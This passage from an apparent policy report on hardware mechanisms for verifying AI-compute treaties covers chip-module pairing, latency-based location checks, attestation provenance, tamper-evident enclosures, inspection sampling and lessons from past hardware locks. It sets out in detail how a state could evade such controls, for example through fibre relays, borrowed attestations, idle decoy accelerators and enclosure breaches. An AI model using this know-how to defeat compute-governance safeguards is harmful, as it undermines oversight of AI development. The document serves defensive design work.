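Existing security chips are far less precise than this. *simTPM* (2019) considers a threshold of 721 microseconds for signed replies between two components of a mobile device. If the reply took no time to compute, it could come from 108 km away. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, cites measurements of about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a trusted platform module. A 1 percent variation in that time would allow a distance of 825 km. With Tee and Happel's 2.9-second fingerprint, the same variation would allow 4,350 km, and the state might gain more by overclocking the chip.

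The timing precision A needs depends on where the state could hide it. A relay to the hidden site adds at least 0.67 milliseconds, because the signal makes a 200 km round trip. Firmware that timed M's replies to within half a millisecond could detect this relay. A relay to a locked room 50 m away adds only about a third of a microsecond, and detecting that would probably require new timing circuits on the accelerator.

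### Location checks over a network

If the state moves A and M together, they still pass any test of how close they are to each other. To detect this, the verifier has to measure their distance from something the state can't move, such as a trusted server (a "landmark") at a known location.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that network delays can be used to locate a chip to within about 10 to 1,000 km. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so each millisecond of round-trip delay corresponds to 100 km of distance. But internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In the report's example, data from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 km, although the cities are about 7,500 km apart. IAPS expects that a verifier might fail to confirm more than half of truthfully reported locations if it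 assumed that signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum and made no allowance for detours.

If the verifier allows for slow traffic, a state could move the devices to the hidden site and still reply in time. Suppose the nearest landmark is 50 km from the declared site. A direct fibre would take 0.5 milliseconds there and back, but ordinary traffic takes 2, so the verifier has to accept 2. The hidden site is at most 150 km from the landmark, and a private fibre could make the round trip in 1.5 milliseconds. At the prices IAPS gives, leasing 100 km of fibre would cost between about $6,000 and $93,000 a month, and one fibre could serve every module at the site. The verifier might notice the delay change suddenly when the state moved the devices, but ordinary network changes can look the same.

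A landmark inside the declared site would be much better. Petrie and colleagues note that a nearby landmark can make the measurement very precise and could itself be another verification device. If M answered within 20 microseconds over fibre, it could be no more than 2 km from the landmark. But this would work only if M could answer that quickly, its key stayed secret, and the verifier could be sure that nobody had moved the landmark.

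### Attestations borrowed from another machine

*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that in 2025 researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that one machine could borrow some GPU attestations from another. This was possible because the attestation wasn't tied to the protected virtual machine that was supposed to be using the GPU.

The remedy is to make the two reports refer to each other, so that a verifier can reject a genuine report from the wrong machine. Intel (2026) documents a combined procedure that attests a protected virtual machine and its NVIDIA accelerators together. This prevents the use of borrowed reports only if each report contains something specific to the other and the signing keys are secure. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a related method for two programs on one processor. They can derive the same key only if they run on the same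 machine, so a nonce relayed through another machine cannot be decrypted. A module and an accelerator are separate chips, so they share a secret only if someone gives them one, and that secret would still work if they were far apart.

Other proposals tie a report to a known owner's machine. In Sakurai's scheme, the organisation that runs a data center signs each processor's unique identifier, and the verifier compares it with the one in the attestation. This comparison adds only about 5 milliseconds, and it means that someone who steals one processor's attestation key can impersonate only that processor. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links the processor's attestation to one from a security chip in the same server. Both methods rely on the data center's owner not to tamper with its own machines. That may be reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to lose,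 but under a treaty the owner is the party suspected of cheating. Both states would have to sign the identifiers instead, as they would in a joint register.

A signed identifier also doesn't show that the machine is still there. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest operator could remove an endorsed machine and keep producing valid proofs until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

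The processor makers don't promise to protect against this kind of adversary. After TEE.fail, AMD said it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside its product's scope, and Intel said its similar position hadn't changed (The Hacker News, 2025). A treaty that relied on these products would therefore need its own physical protection for them.

### Work done on another accelerator

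In the remaining case, A and M stay at the declared site, a few centimetres apart, with their keys intact, but A sits idle while H does the work. M can truthfully sign that A has done nothing forbidden, and no test of identity or distance will find anything wrong.

The state might want to use H's results openly. Suppose the agreement limits each model to 10²⁶ operations. The state uses 9 × 10²⁵ on H, loads the half-trained model into A and uses another 9 × 10²⁵ there. If M counts only what A did, it will certify a model trained with almost twice the limit.

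The certificate therefore has to describe how the result came about. Petrie and Aarne propose a log that travels with the data:

1. Each accelerator restarts with empty memory, and its module creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. Whenever an accelerator sends data to another, its module attaches a list of every session that could have influenced the data, with the number of operations in each.
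3. The receiving module adds any new sessions to its own list. For sessions it already has, it keeps the higher count.

Keeping a separate count for each accelerator prevents double counting. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, a single running total would reach 5,000 instead of 3,000 because it would count the first 2,000 twice. A log with separate counts for a million accelerators would take up only about 30 MB.

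H's half-trained model has no such log, so M would record it as outside data. The rules could require an auditor to confirm where outside data came from, or require a wait of several months before anyone could use it. Small inputs, such as users' questions, could enter freely as long as M recorded their total size, because a model the size of Llama 3 (810 GB) would be hard to pass off as questions.

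M also has to check that A did the work in the log. Petrie and Aarne suggest recomputing a random sample of the results, but a correct result could still have come from H. To rule that out, M would need to monitor the inputs arriving and the results leaving, ideally through an interlock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a check on the whole site: declared jobs must be reproducible and must together account for the computing capacity in use, as estimated from sensors such as power meters.

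The state could also attach module M's sensors to an idle accelerator in the same rack while accelerator A, which M licenses, does forbidden work. An interlock on A's own data path would guard against this too.

| Case | Property that defeats it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The state moves M to H | Pairing | Moving A and M together, or abusing the re-pairing procedure |
| The state copies M | A private key that nobody can extract | A hidden copy that never contacts the verifier |
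| M answers A from a distance | Proximity, shown by timed replies | Relays within one building, unless both chips have precise timing circuits |
| A sits idle beside M while H works | A signed record that ties each result to the computation behind it | Work whose results never enter a declared site |

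## Sealing the chip and the module in one enclosure

Someone has to reach the connections between the module and the accelerator to unplug the module, relay its replies or attach its sensors to another chip. An enclosure around both blocks that access. If nobody can separate the two unnoticed, the accelerator doesn't need to check for the module, so an enclosure can make the chip manufacturer's cooperation unnecessary.

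Security depends more on the enclosure for an unmodified accelerator than for one that requires a keyed reply. *SoK* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2025), a review of more than fifty attacks on circuit boards, distinguishes connections that cryptography can protect from those it can't. If two chips authenticate each other and encrypt their messages, tampering with the wires between them achieves little, so an attacker has to alter the chips themselves, whose features are a hundred to a million times smaller than those on a board. Cryptography can't protect power supplies and other simple signals in this way. An unmodified accelerator doesn't authenticate its module, so the security of the pair depends entirely on the enclosure.

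### Choosing the size of the enclosure

| Boundary | Attack surface | Repair | Speed of deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Smallest, and altering the circuits probably takes advanced tools such as a focused ion beam | Replace the whole chip | Slowest, if the chip's manufacturer has to build it in |
| Circuit board | Small, but all the board's power and data connections cross it | Replace the board | Slow, because the enclosure must fit each board design |
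| Tray of four accelerators | Larger, with openings for coolant and cables | Replace the tray | Faster, if the tray keeps its standard dimensions |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | Large, and one breach exposes all 72 | Open it often, or leave failed parts inside | Faster still |
| Building | Every entrance, cable and employee | Work inside under supervision | Probably fastest |

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular accelerator. But larger enclosures also save an attacker a lot of work. Suppose a state has left an agreement and wants to free 100,000 accelerators, and each enclosure takes a team two days to open without destroying the contents. 100 teams would need about five and a half years if each enclosure held one accelerator, but four weeks if each held 72.

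The choice between sealing a tray and sealing a rack also determines which links need encryption. The scale-up links between accelerators leave a sealed tray, so the operator could connect them to other equipment. In a sealed rack they stay inside, and a module at the boundary only has to control the slower network connections. A rack enclosure therefore closes the gap left by an interlock in the network card. But the 72 accelerators can still work together as one machine, unless the module can monitor what happens inside the rack.

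Enclosures can also be nested, so that the outer one makes it harder to bring tools close enough to attack the inner one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) suggests keeping each group of accelerators a few feet from other equipment, partly to stop nearby devices from picking up stray signals.

They also describe a sealed shipping container for states that want to hide the location of their military computers. Both sides would check the contents at a joint facility, and the owner could then take the container anywhere. It would keep reporting that its walls were intact, and if the reports stopped for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. One problem is that the container's sensors might reveal its location, for instance by recording exactly when a distant noise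 arrived.

### Detecting a break-in

Most tamper sensors make an electrical measurement of the enclosure and compare it with an earlier one:

- A *conductive mesh* consists of fine conducting paths that run back and forth through the wall. Cutting or bridging a path changes its resistance.
- A *capacitance sensor* measures how much charge a conductor in the wall holds at a given voltage. This changes if someone damages the conductor or brings certain materials close to it.
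- A *radio sensor* sends a signal around the inside of the enclosure and records how it reflects. An object pushed through the wall changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes.

An outside developer could build any of these into an enclosure for existing accelerators. All of them need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could turn off the power before cutting. Petrie and Aarne recommend adding sensors for radiation, lasers, temperature and voltage disturbances, and letting several sensors trigger the response independently. This avoids a single point of failure, but each extra sensor adds false alarms.

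Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, explains how bank security modules reached their present form. These are small computers that protect the keys for customers' PINs. Early ones used switches that cut power to the key memory when someone opened the lid. To fix weaknesses in each successive design, manufacturers added light and tilt sensors, then set the electronics in hard epoxy, and finally surrounded them with a sensing mesh.

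| Class of weakness | Property the enclosure needs |
|---|---|
| A technician disables the sensors on one visit and takes the keys on the next | Batteries and other serviceable parts outside the sealed core |
| Someone removes the epoxy without breaking the sensing wires | Conductive paths that are hard to find and reconnect |
| Cold memory keeps its contents after losing power | Temperature alarms that act while the memory can still be erased |
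| Memory retains a trace of a key stored for years | Keys that don't stay unchanged in the same cells |
| Stray signals reveal the keys | Metal shielding inside the mesh, and a filtered power supply |

Anderson considers the maintenance engineer the difficult opponent, because a guard who doesn't understand the equipment can't tell a repair from an attack. Under a treaty, the operator employs the engineers, so inspectors need enough expertise to follow their work.

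### A secret key in the wall

A PUF can detect damage without a battery if the module derives its key from the enclosure's conductive mesh instead of from memory cells. If someone has cut the wall, measurements of the mesh differ too much for the error correction to recover the key. The module can then no longer sign with that key or decrypt data that depends on it.

The damage remains while the power is off, so the module will detect it at the next start. However, error correction that allows for changes with temperature and age may also mask a small hole.

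Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. An attacker might also read the key from the module's circuits while the module is using it. They suggest arranging the parts so that nobody can reach those circuits without first destroying the PUF, and adding active sensors to catch fast attacks.

### Stopping the accelerator after a break-in

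A bank's security module only has to erase its keys when it detects an attack, because the thief wants the keys. A state that has left an agreement wants to use the accelerator, and erasing the module's keys doesn't prevent that. It stops the module from signing records or licences, but an unmodified accelerator can run without them.

| Response | Effect on an unmodified accelerator | Can it be retrofitted? |
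|---|---|---|
| Erase the module's keys | None | Yes |
| Destroy a PUF key that decrypts the accelerator's firmware | Stops it until the owner finds another copy of the firmware | Perhaps, with access to the firmware |
| Discharge capacitors into the accelerator | Permanent damage, if the surge arrives in time | Yes |
| Change antifuses in the accelerator | None, because an unmodified accelerator has no such fuses | No |

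Petrie and Aarne consider the capacitors a good option for a retrofit, because a circuit beside the accelerator could charge them during normal operation and the die would not have to change. This is probably the only response in the table that could permanently disable an unmodified accelerator.

An antifuse starts as an open connection, and a high voltage closes it permanently. A manufacturer could spread thousands or millions of antifuses across the die and design the chip to work only while they remain in the right pattern. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be highly effective, but it requires the manufacturer's cooperation, which the enclosure was meant to make unnecessary.

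They also mention reactive materials on the chip's surface, which they call more experimental. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported mixed results from physically destroying GPUs. It acknowledged that such a product would need safety and transport approvals.

A destructive response makes false alarms expensive. At $30,000 per accelerator, a false alarm that destroyed a full rack would cost about $2.2 million. Suppose 100,000 accelerators sit in 1,389 sealed racks, each with ten sensors that can trigger the response independently. If each sensor gave one false alarm in 1,000 years, the operator would still lose about 14 racks a year. Requiring two sensors to agree would prevent most of these losses, but an attacker could then stop the response by defeating one sensor.

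Temperature causes the most trouble, according to Anderson. Security modules that erase themselves when frozen can't safely be sent by ordinary air freight, because aircraft holds can reach −40 °C. Anderson's team bought some on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

If the aim is only to detect cheating, the enclosure doesn't have to destroy anything. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator regularly send a signal that all is well, so that inspectors can investigate any that fails to send one on time.

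### How well existing enclosures have held up

The strongest evidence comes from cryptographic hardware. FIPS 140, a US government standard, rates its physical protection from level 1 to level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at level 4, made by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Anderson describes a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, and says experts often find level 3 devices easy to attack.

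IBM's 4758, a plug-in card that cost about $4,000, was the first device to reach the top level, according to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*. Its sensing layer was a plastic sheet containing conductors in four overlapping zigzag patterns, embedded in a chemically similar material that made the conductors hard to find. Anderson and several students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the card and never found a way through its physical defences.

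Petrie and Aarne mention that an older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, was broken, and they cite the Cambridge work on it. But according to the University of Cambridge, that attack affected only cards running a banking program called CCA. Anderson and Mike Bond found that a programmer could make CCA leak keys or PINs by sending it a series of permitted commands, without breaching the enclosure. A verification module could fail in the same way if an operator found a sequence of valid requests that made it approve forbidden work.

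The 4758's record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a similar enclosure would work for an accelerator. The card only had to erase its keys, whereas an accelerator's enclosure may have to destroy the chip. The attackers were a university team rather than a state. The card also produced little heat, since a standard PCI card can draw at most 25 watts.

Weaker enclosures have a poorer record. Anderson reports that in 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a working, battery-powered chip protected by wires in epoxy. Petrie and Aarne cite work by Roger Johnston and colleagues as evidence that some seals used for arms control in the Cold War can be broken. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining several kinds of seal with cameras, which most data centers already have.

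Researchers have not measured well how newer methods for detecting tampering with circuit boards perform. Harrison and colleagues conclude that sound cryptographic design and careful implementation could prevent most of the attacks they reviewed. They would use tamper detection to protect simple signals and as a second line of defence. However, they found few studies that measured how much a realistic attack disturbs a board or how reliably a sensor detects it, and no comprehensive study of how much temperature and manufacturing differences affect the readings. Researchers usually test each method on their own examples, so the results are hard to compare.

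At least two companies are working on enclosures or tamper responses for AI hardware. TamperSec develops enclosures that data centers could add to existing servers. In the company's recruitment post, jonathan h writes that the enclosures prevent nanometre-scale changes to AI chips, but gives no test results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites Happel for this work, but the reference leads only to TamperSec's website. Earendil promises a tamper response that instantly and irreversibly destroys the hardware.

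*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an overview of the field, found little public information about how secure either company's product is. It also reported that there were no active flexHEG projects, despite about $4 million in funding in November 2024. It estimated a 50 percent chance that fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware would be on sale before 2030, but described such estimates as largely intuitive.

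Other forecasts depend on what the enclosure has to do. Petrie and Aarne think a team could develop a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centers in one to three years, with 2 to 10 person-years of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to five years for chips that stop working after tampering, and says some approaches would suit existing chips. None of these figures comes from a finished accelerator enclosure that independent attackers have tested.

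### Removing up to 1,200 watts per chip

A chip that gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat is hard to cool inside a sealed enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe two basic layouts, one with the enclosure wall between the chip and its cooling plate, and one with the wall around both.

A wall under the cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat well, because the temperature difference across it equals the heat flow multiplied by the wall's thermal resistance. Even a resistance of 0.01 °C per watt would make a 1,200-watt chip 12 °C hotter.

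If the cooling plate is inside the enclosure, the heat has to leave by another route. Air cooling needs large openings, because removing 1,200 watts takes about 100 litres of air per second if the air warms by 10 °C. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam, which leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could detect changes in the foam's shape.

Liquid cooling is much easier to combine with an enclosure. For the same temperature rise, water needs a flow of only about 0.03 litres per second, so the openings can be small. The liquid could also circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside. Only heat would then cross the wall at that point, but if the pump inside failed, someone might have to open the enclosure.

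### How often someone would have to open a sealed unit

Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times, which gives a rough idea of how often accelerators need attention. Petrie and Aarne quote the Llama 3 paper as attributing 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware issues. Some of the 466 were planned, so hardware caused at most 363 of them.

That is up to 6.7 hardware interruptions a day, or about 0.15 per accelerator per year. Many of these may have needed only a restart, and some may have come from equipment that would be outside the enclosure. The table therefore also shows a rate of 5 percent a year, for the case where about one interruption in three requires opening the unit.

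| Sealed unit | Time between openings if every hardware interruption needs one | Time between openings at 5% per accelerator per year |
|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 6.5 years | 20 years |
| Tray of 4 | 20 months | 5 years |
| Rack of 72 | 33 days | 101 days |

At either rate, an operator could often leave a sealed accelerator or tray closed for years, but would have to open a sealed rack several times a year. Each opening breaks the seal and gives the operator a chance to disguise tampering as maintenance. Harack and colleagues propose having an inspector watch the repairs, and call for more research on how much this would slow them. A replacement accelerator would also need its own module or a jointly authorised new pairing.

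The alternative is to seal in some spare accelerators and leave failed ones where they are. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, a rack of 72 would lose an average of 3.6 accelerators annually. If 64 were enough for its work, the rack would have about a 99 percent chance of going a year without being opened, assuming independent failures. The eight spares would cost $240,000. At a failure rate of 15 percent, about a quarter of the rack would have to be spare to give the same chance.

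Spare accelerators help only if the software and network can work around failures. Petrie and Aarne expect this to be easier in an NVL72 rack, where every accelerator connects to central switches. Google's TPUs pass data from neighbour to neighbour in a grid, so one failed chip disrupts the routes other chips use. A failed switch or coolant pump could still stop a whole sealed rack, however many spares it contains.

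### How many enclosures to inspect

If an enclosure only shows evidence of tampering, someone has to look at it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes random inspections a condition for relying on tamper evidence. Suppose the operator has altered a fraction *p* of the units. One random inspection misses them with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that *k* inspections find at least one is

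1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The formula holds only if an inspector always recognises an altered unit. If the inspector notices the damage with probability *d*, *pd* replaces *p*.

| Share of units altered | Inspections for a 95% chance, if inspectors always notice | If they notice half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |

The number of inspections required depends mainly on the share of units altered, not on the number of units. At a site with 100,000 individually sealed accelerators, inspectors would need to examine 299, or 0.3 percent. If the same accelerators were in 1,389 sealed racks, they would need to examine about 270 racks, or a fifth of the total. This is slightly fewer than 299 because they would not inspect the same rack twice.

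A state that wanted to do a large training run would have to alter far more than 1 percent of its accelerators. To repeat the Llama 3 run in 54 days, it would need 16,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, and 18 random inspections would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered accelerator. With only 1,000 accelerators, the same run would take about two years and four months.

The inspections also have to happen quickly enough. If inspectors spread 300 visits evenly over a year, they would make about 44 in 54 days. A state that altered 1 percent of its units would then have a 64 percent chance of escaping detection during that time. That chance would be higher if the state knew which units the inspectors would choose, so inspectors should pick the units on arrival and prevent anyone from moving equipment until they finish.

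If an attack leaves no visible trace, *d* is zero, and so is the chance of detection, however many units the inspectors examine. Before relying on the formula, the parties would have to estimate *d* by having skilled attackers open some enclosures and checking whether inspectors could tell which ones had been opened.

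## What software dongles, car immobilizers and console locks show

No one has yet tested a finished accelerator gate against skilled attackers. But since the early 1980s, manufacturers have sold products that won't work without a second product, and attackers have had decades to try to defeat these locks.

### Locks in software, cartridges and graphics cards

A software dongle is a small device that comes with an expensive program and plugs into the customer's computer. The program sends the dongle a request and stops if the reply is wrong. Early dongles returned a fixed value, and later ones used a secret key to answer a changing challenge. This made little difference, because the program that checked the reply ran on the customer's own machine, and someone could alter it to ignore the reply. How long this took depended on how many people wanted the program. Anyone could then use the altered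 copy without any skill.

A program's check for its dongle could be deleted, so dongle makers moved part of the program into the dongle, such as a calculation or the key to an encrypted section. Deleting the check then left the program without something it needed. Petrie's off-switches withhold essential logic for the same reason. The check on an accelerator is also harder to remove than one on a desktop computer, because secure boot prevents the owner from altering the firmware that makes it.

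Nintendo's NES console, which went on sale in the United States in 1985, used hardware to check game cartridges. The console contained a lock chip, and each authorised cartridge contained a key chip. Both chips ran a program called 10NES, and the console rejected any cartridge that didn't send the expected stream of data. The check relied on keeping the program secret, but every authorised cartridge contained a copy of it.

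The ruling of the U.S. Court of Appeals, Federal Circuit, in *Atari Games Corp. v. Nintendo of America Inc* (1992) describes how Atari Games copied Nintendo's console lock. In 1986, Atari monitored the signals between the lock's chips, then peeled the chips apart and examined them under a microscope, but neither method revealed enough to copy the lock. In 1988, Atari's lawyer obtained the source code from the US Copyright Office by falsely stating that Nintendo had already sued. Atari used the code to correct its microscope readings and built a chip whose signals worked just like the genuine ones. Atari began selling its own cartridges in 1989, according to The MIT Press Reader's *How Nintendo Bled Atari Games to Death*, after the lock had held for about four years.

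Nintendo then relied on the law. It held a patent and a copyright on the lock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nintendo Wins Court Order Halting Rivals*, and the courts stopped Atari from using the copied program while the case continued. Nintendo's next console, the Super Nintendo, had a new version of the lock chip. The main processor never needed the chip to run games, and Nintendo left it out of a redesigned NES in 1993.

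In February 2021, NVIDIA released the RTX 3060, a graphics card that slowed to about half speed when it detected the calculations for mining Ethereum. The check was in the card's firmware and the driver on the owner's computer, with no second device involved. Its security depended on NVIDIA's signing key and on miners not knowing exactly how the detection worked.

Within a month, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver for developers that left out the mining limit. The driver was genuine, so the cards accepted it, and NVIDIA couldn't recall the copies people had downloaded. Cards made from May onward required a newer driver. By August, mining programs could evade enough of the detection to regain about 70 percent of full speed on the newer cards, and by May 2022 they reached full speed. NVIDIA removed the limit that October, after Ethereum stopped using mining.

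A licence check would avoid the second failure, but a verification module has to recognise forbidden work, so operators would have the same incentive to disguise that work. The driver release also shows that a manufacturer can accidentally undo its own lock.

### Car keys with secret ciphers

An electronic immobilizer is closer to the gate that an accelerator needs. A small radio chip in the car key, called a transponder, answers a challenge from the car, and the engine won't start without the right answer. The car's own electronics do the check, so getting rid of the key doesn't bypass it.

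One widely used transponder, made by Texas Instruments, held a 40-bit secret key and used DST40, a cipher whose design the company kept secret. Bono, Green and colleagues (2005), in *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, worked out the cipher from a rough published diagram and the replies of an ordinary transponder. With 16 programmable chips working in parallel and only two recorded replies, they could find the right key among about 1.1 trillion possible values in under an hour. They then started a 2005 Ford with a plain metal key and a device that imitated the transponder.

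Bono and colleagues recommended a public algorithm with a longer key, such as 128-bit AES. But this would need a larger and more expensive chip, and replacing the existing keys would cost a lot. A carmaker might also take years to introduce a new cipher. Texas Instruments kept making the old transponder for customers who cared more about speed and price, according to CIO Insight's *RSA Finds More Security Flaws in RFID* (2005).

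Megamos Crypto, another secret cipher for car keys, had a 96-bit key. At the speed of the DST40 search, trying every 96-bit key would take about 8 trillion years. Yet Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, found flaws in the cipher and a separate weakness in how the transponder updated its key. The second weakness let them recover a key and start the car in 30 minutes. Some carmakers had also chosen weak keys, which the researchers could recover in a few minutes on a laptop. The High Court in London prohibited the paper's planned publication in 2013, which delayed it by two years but left the cars unrepaired.

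The Texas Instruments transponder also served as a payment tag at ExxonMobil filling stations. Bono and colleagues copied their own tag and used the copy to buy fuel several times in one day. However, ExxonMobil told them that its network checked for suspicious purchases and could disable a tag. A car has no such backup, because it checks the key without contacting anyone. An accelerator that reports to inspectors is like the payment tag, since unusual activity may still reveal a copied key. After a state expels the inspectors, its accelerators are like the car, and only the lock can stop them from running.

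Keyless entry made cars vulnerable to relay attacks, which better ciphers can't prevent. The car assumes that any key that answers correctly is nearby, so thieves can relay the car's messages to a key inside the owner's house. Some later keys switch off when they haven't moved for a while, and others use a form of distance bounding.

### Why later consoles held longer

Games consoles are a better comparison for physical access to accelerators than cars are, because a console's owner may also be the attacker, with the machine at home and unlimited time to work on it.

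The original Xbox, released in 2001, checked the signature on its software. But Microsoft stored the first start-up program and a secret key outside the main processor, because a processor with room for them would have cost more. As Harrison and colleagues explain, the program and key crossed the circuit board unencrypted because Microsoft assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to read. A student did so about six months after the console went on sale. Microsoft changed the key but sent the new one over the same connection, so attackers could read that too.

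The Xbox 360, released in 2005, had a much better design but still had several mistakes. Attackers first exploited a software flaw, little more than a year after release. After Microsoft fixed it, attackers found a way to make the processor skip a check by disturbing its reset signal. Microsoft moved or removed the exposed signals that helped them, but this only slowed them down. Harrison and colleagues report that Microsoft stopped this attack by adding random delays, repeating the checks and filtering the reset signal on the die.

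For the Xbox One, released in 2013, Microsoft put the first check inside the main chip. Chen (2019) explained in the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that the design treats everything the chip reads from flash storage, the hard drive or even working memory as untrusted. Reading or changing signals on the board therefore gains an attacker very little. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft could also replace every layer of software and its keys, except for a very small start-up program in the chip's permanent memory, so breaking one version did not open the next.

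That program failed in March 2026, after more than 12 years. Markus Gaasedelen took control of the console by disturbing the chip's power supply at two precise moments. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* (2026) reported that Microsoft can't repair consoles it has already sold, because the fault affects code built into the silicon. But the attack requires difficult changes to each console and doesn't work on the later One S and One X models, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived Xbox One receives its first major hack* (2026). *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018) mentions that Microsoft had added protection against this kind of disturbance to the One X.

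A check built into the main chip can still be defeated early. Nintendo's Switch, released in 2017, also had its first check inside the main chip, an NVIDIA Tegra. In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the chip's permanent start-up code, which Nintendo could fix only in newly made consoles. The Xbox One's designers had kept their console's start-up code very small and repeated its important steps.

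The Xbox One may have gone unbroken for 12 years partly because attackers had less reason to break it. From 2016, Microsoft let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, and most of the console's games were also available on ordinary computers.

### Did a breakable lock reduce car theft?

Thieves still stole cars with immobilizers, but much less often. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where a European rule provided a natural experiment. The rule required every new car sold in the European Union from October 1998 to have an immobilizer. Manufacturers had already begun adding them, at different times for different models.

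The first version of the study, van Ours and Vollaard's *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), compares the theft rates of 24 car models from 1995 to 2008. For each model, it compares cars made before and after the immobilizer became standard. It controls for the car's age, because older cars attract different thieves, and for the calendar year, because theft was already falling. The study also checks whether thieves turned to cars without immobilizers.

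They did, to some extent. The 2013 version estimates that theft fell by 72 percent for cars with immobilizers and rose by 26 percent for cars without them, and gives a net reduction of 46 percent. But these figures are coefficients on the logarithm of the theft rate, and reading them directly as percentages exaggerates large falls. A coefficient of −0.46 actually means a fall of

1 − *e*<sup>−0.46</sup> = 37 percent.

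*The engine immobiliser* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2016) estimates that immobilizers reduced car theft by a net 40 percent. Manufacturers had to fit 34 cars with the €50 device to prevent one theft, at a total cost of €1,700. The 2013 version of the paper cites an estimate of about €6,600 for the social cost of a vehicle theft, so immobilizers were well worth their price even though they could be broken.

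The reduction in theft varied widely by type of car. Converted the same way, the 2013 coefficients imply that theft fell by about half for the two cheapest classes but only 15 percent for executive cars, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect. The cheap cars had attracted mainly joyriders and other opportunists, while professionals stole more of the expensive ones. After about ten years, thieves learned to reprogram a car's electronics so it would start without the original key. An accelerator would have the same weakness if its operator could pair it with a new module without anyone else's involvement.

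Farrell (2025), in *The great American car crime decline*, argues that the Dutch estimate is too low. Some cars already had immobilizers when the study period began, and it left out luxury and sports cars. It also measured displacement while there were still plenty of unprotected cars to steal. In the United States, Farrell compared General Motors models that received an early immobilizer from 1986 with similar models that did not:

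| New cars stolen per 1,000 produced | 1983–1988 | 1992–1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that received immobilizers | 9.53 | 2.09 |
| Similar models without them | 4.46 | 4.30 |

Theft of the protected models fell by 78 percent, or 77 percent relative to the comparison group. This is strong evidence that the device protected those cars. Farrell also attributes the whole 80 percent fall in American vehicle theft between 1990 and 2020 to immobilizers. The comparison can't establish that, because it covers only new cars up to 1995, and Farrell thinks some thieves moved to other manufacturers' models.

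Car manufacturers also had to keep improving their immobilizers. General Motors replaced its first system after people found weaknesses in it, and Britain went through six generations of immobilizer standards between 1993 and 2014. In the 2020s, thefts of Kia and Hyundai cars rose sharply in the United States, where the companies had sold many models without immobilizers.

Subsidies did not persuade enough car owners in Western Australia to fit immobilizers voluntarily. According to Potter and Thomas's *Engine Immobilisers*, the state introduced the subsidies in 1997, but fewer owners were using them by 1999, and it then made immobilizers compulsory.

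### A state is not a car thief or a hobbyist

The immobilizer study measures how well a lock protects an owner who wants the lock. A car thief usually has a few minutes in a street where someone may be watching, whereas a state that has left an agreement owns the accelerators and can work on them for months. Such a state is also more like the professionals who stole executive cars than like the joyriders.

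A lock on AI accelerators also has to meet a stricter standard than a car immobilizer. Preventing 40 percent of car thefts is a great benefit because each prevented theft spares someone a loss. But an agreement between two states can fail if just one of them unlocks enough accelerators for a forbidden training run, even if the lock would have stopped nearly everyone else.

A state attacking accelerators would also have a far larger budget than someone attacking a console. Harrison and colleagues cite Chen's explanation that Microsoft did not worry about attacks on the Xbox One's silicon, because they would cost more than several video games. That reasoning doesn't apply to 100,000 accelerators worth $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. A state could spend $100 million on a laboratory and add only $1,000 to the cost of each accelerator. Harrison and colleagues treat attacks on chips as a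 realistic threat when the adversary is a state. A court order like the one that restrained Atari also can't restrain a state.

A hobbyist needs to unlock only one console, but a state would need thousands of accelerators, so it matters whether people can copy an attack or must repeat it on each device. Once someone had altered a program to ignore its dongle, or found a driver without NVIDIA's mining limit, others could copy that software with almost no effort. Gaasedelen's attack requires work on every console. If a similar attack on an accelerator took a technician one day, 100 technicians would need 160 days to unlock the 16,000 accelerators needed to repeat the Llama 3 training run. That delay might give other states time to respond, but it wouldn't stop a state that had openly left the agreement.

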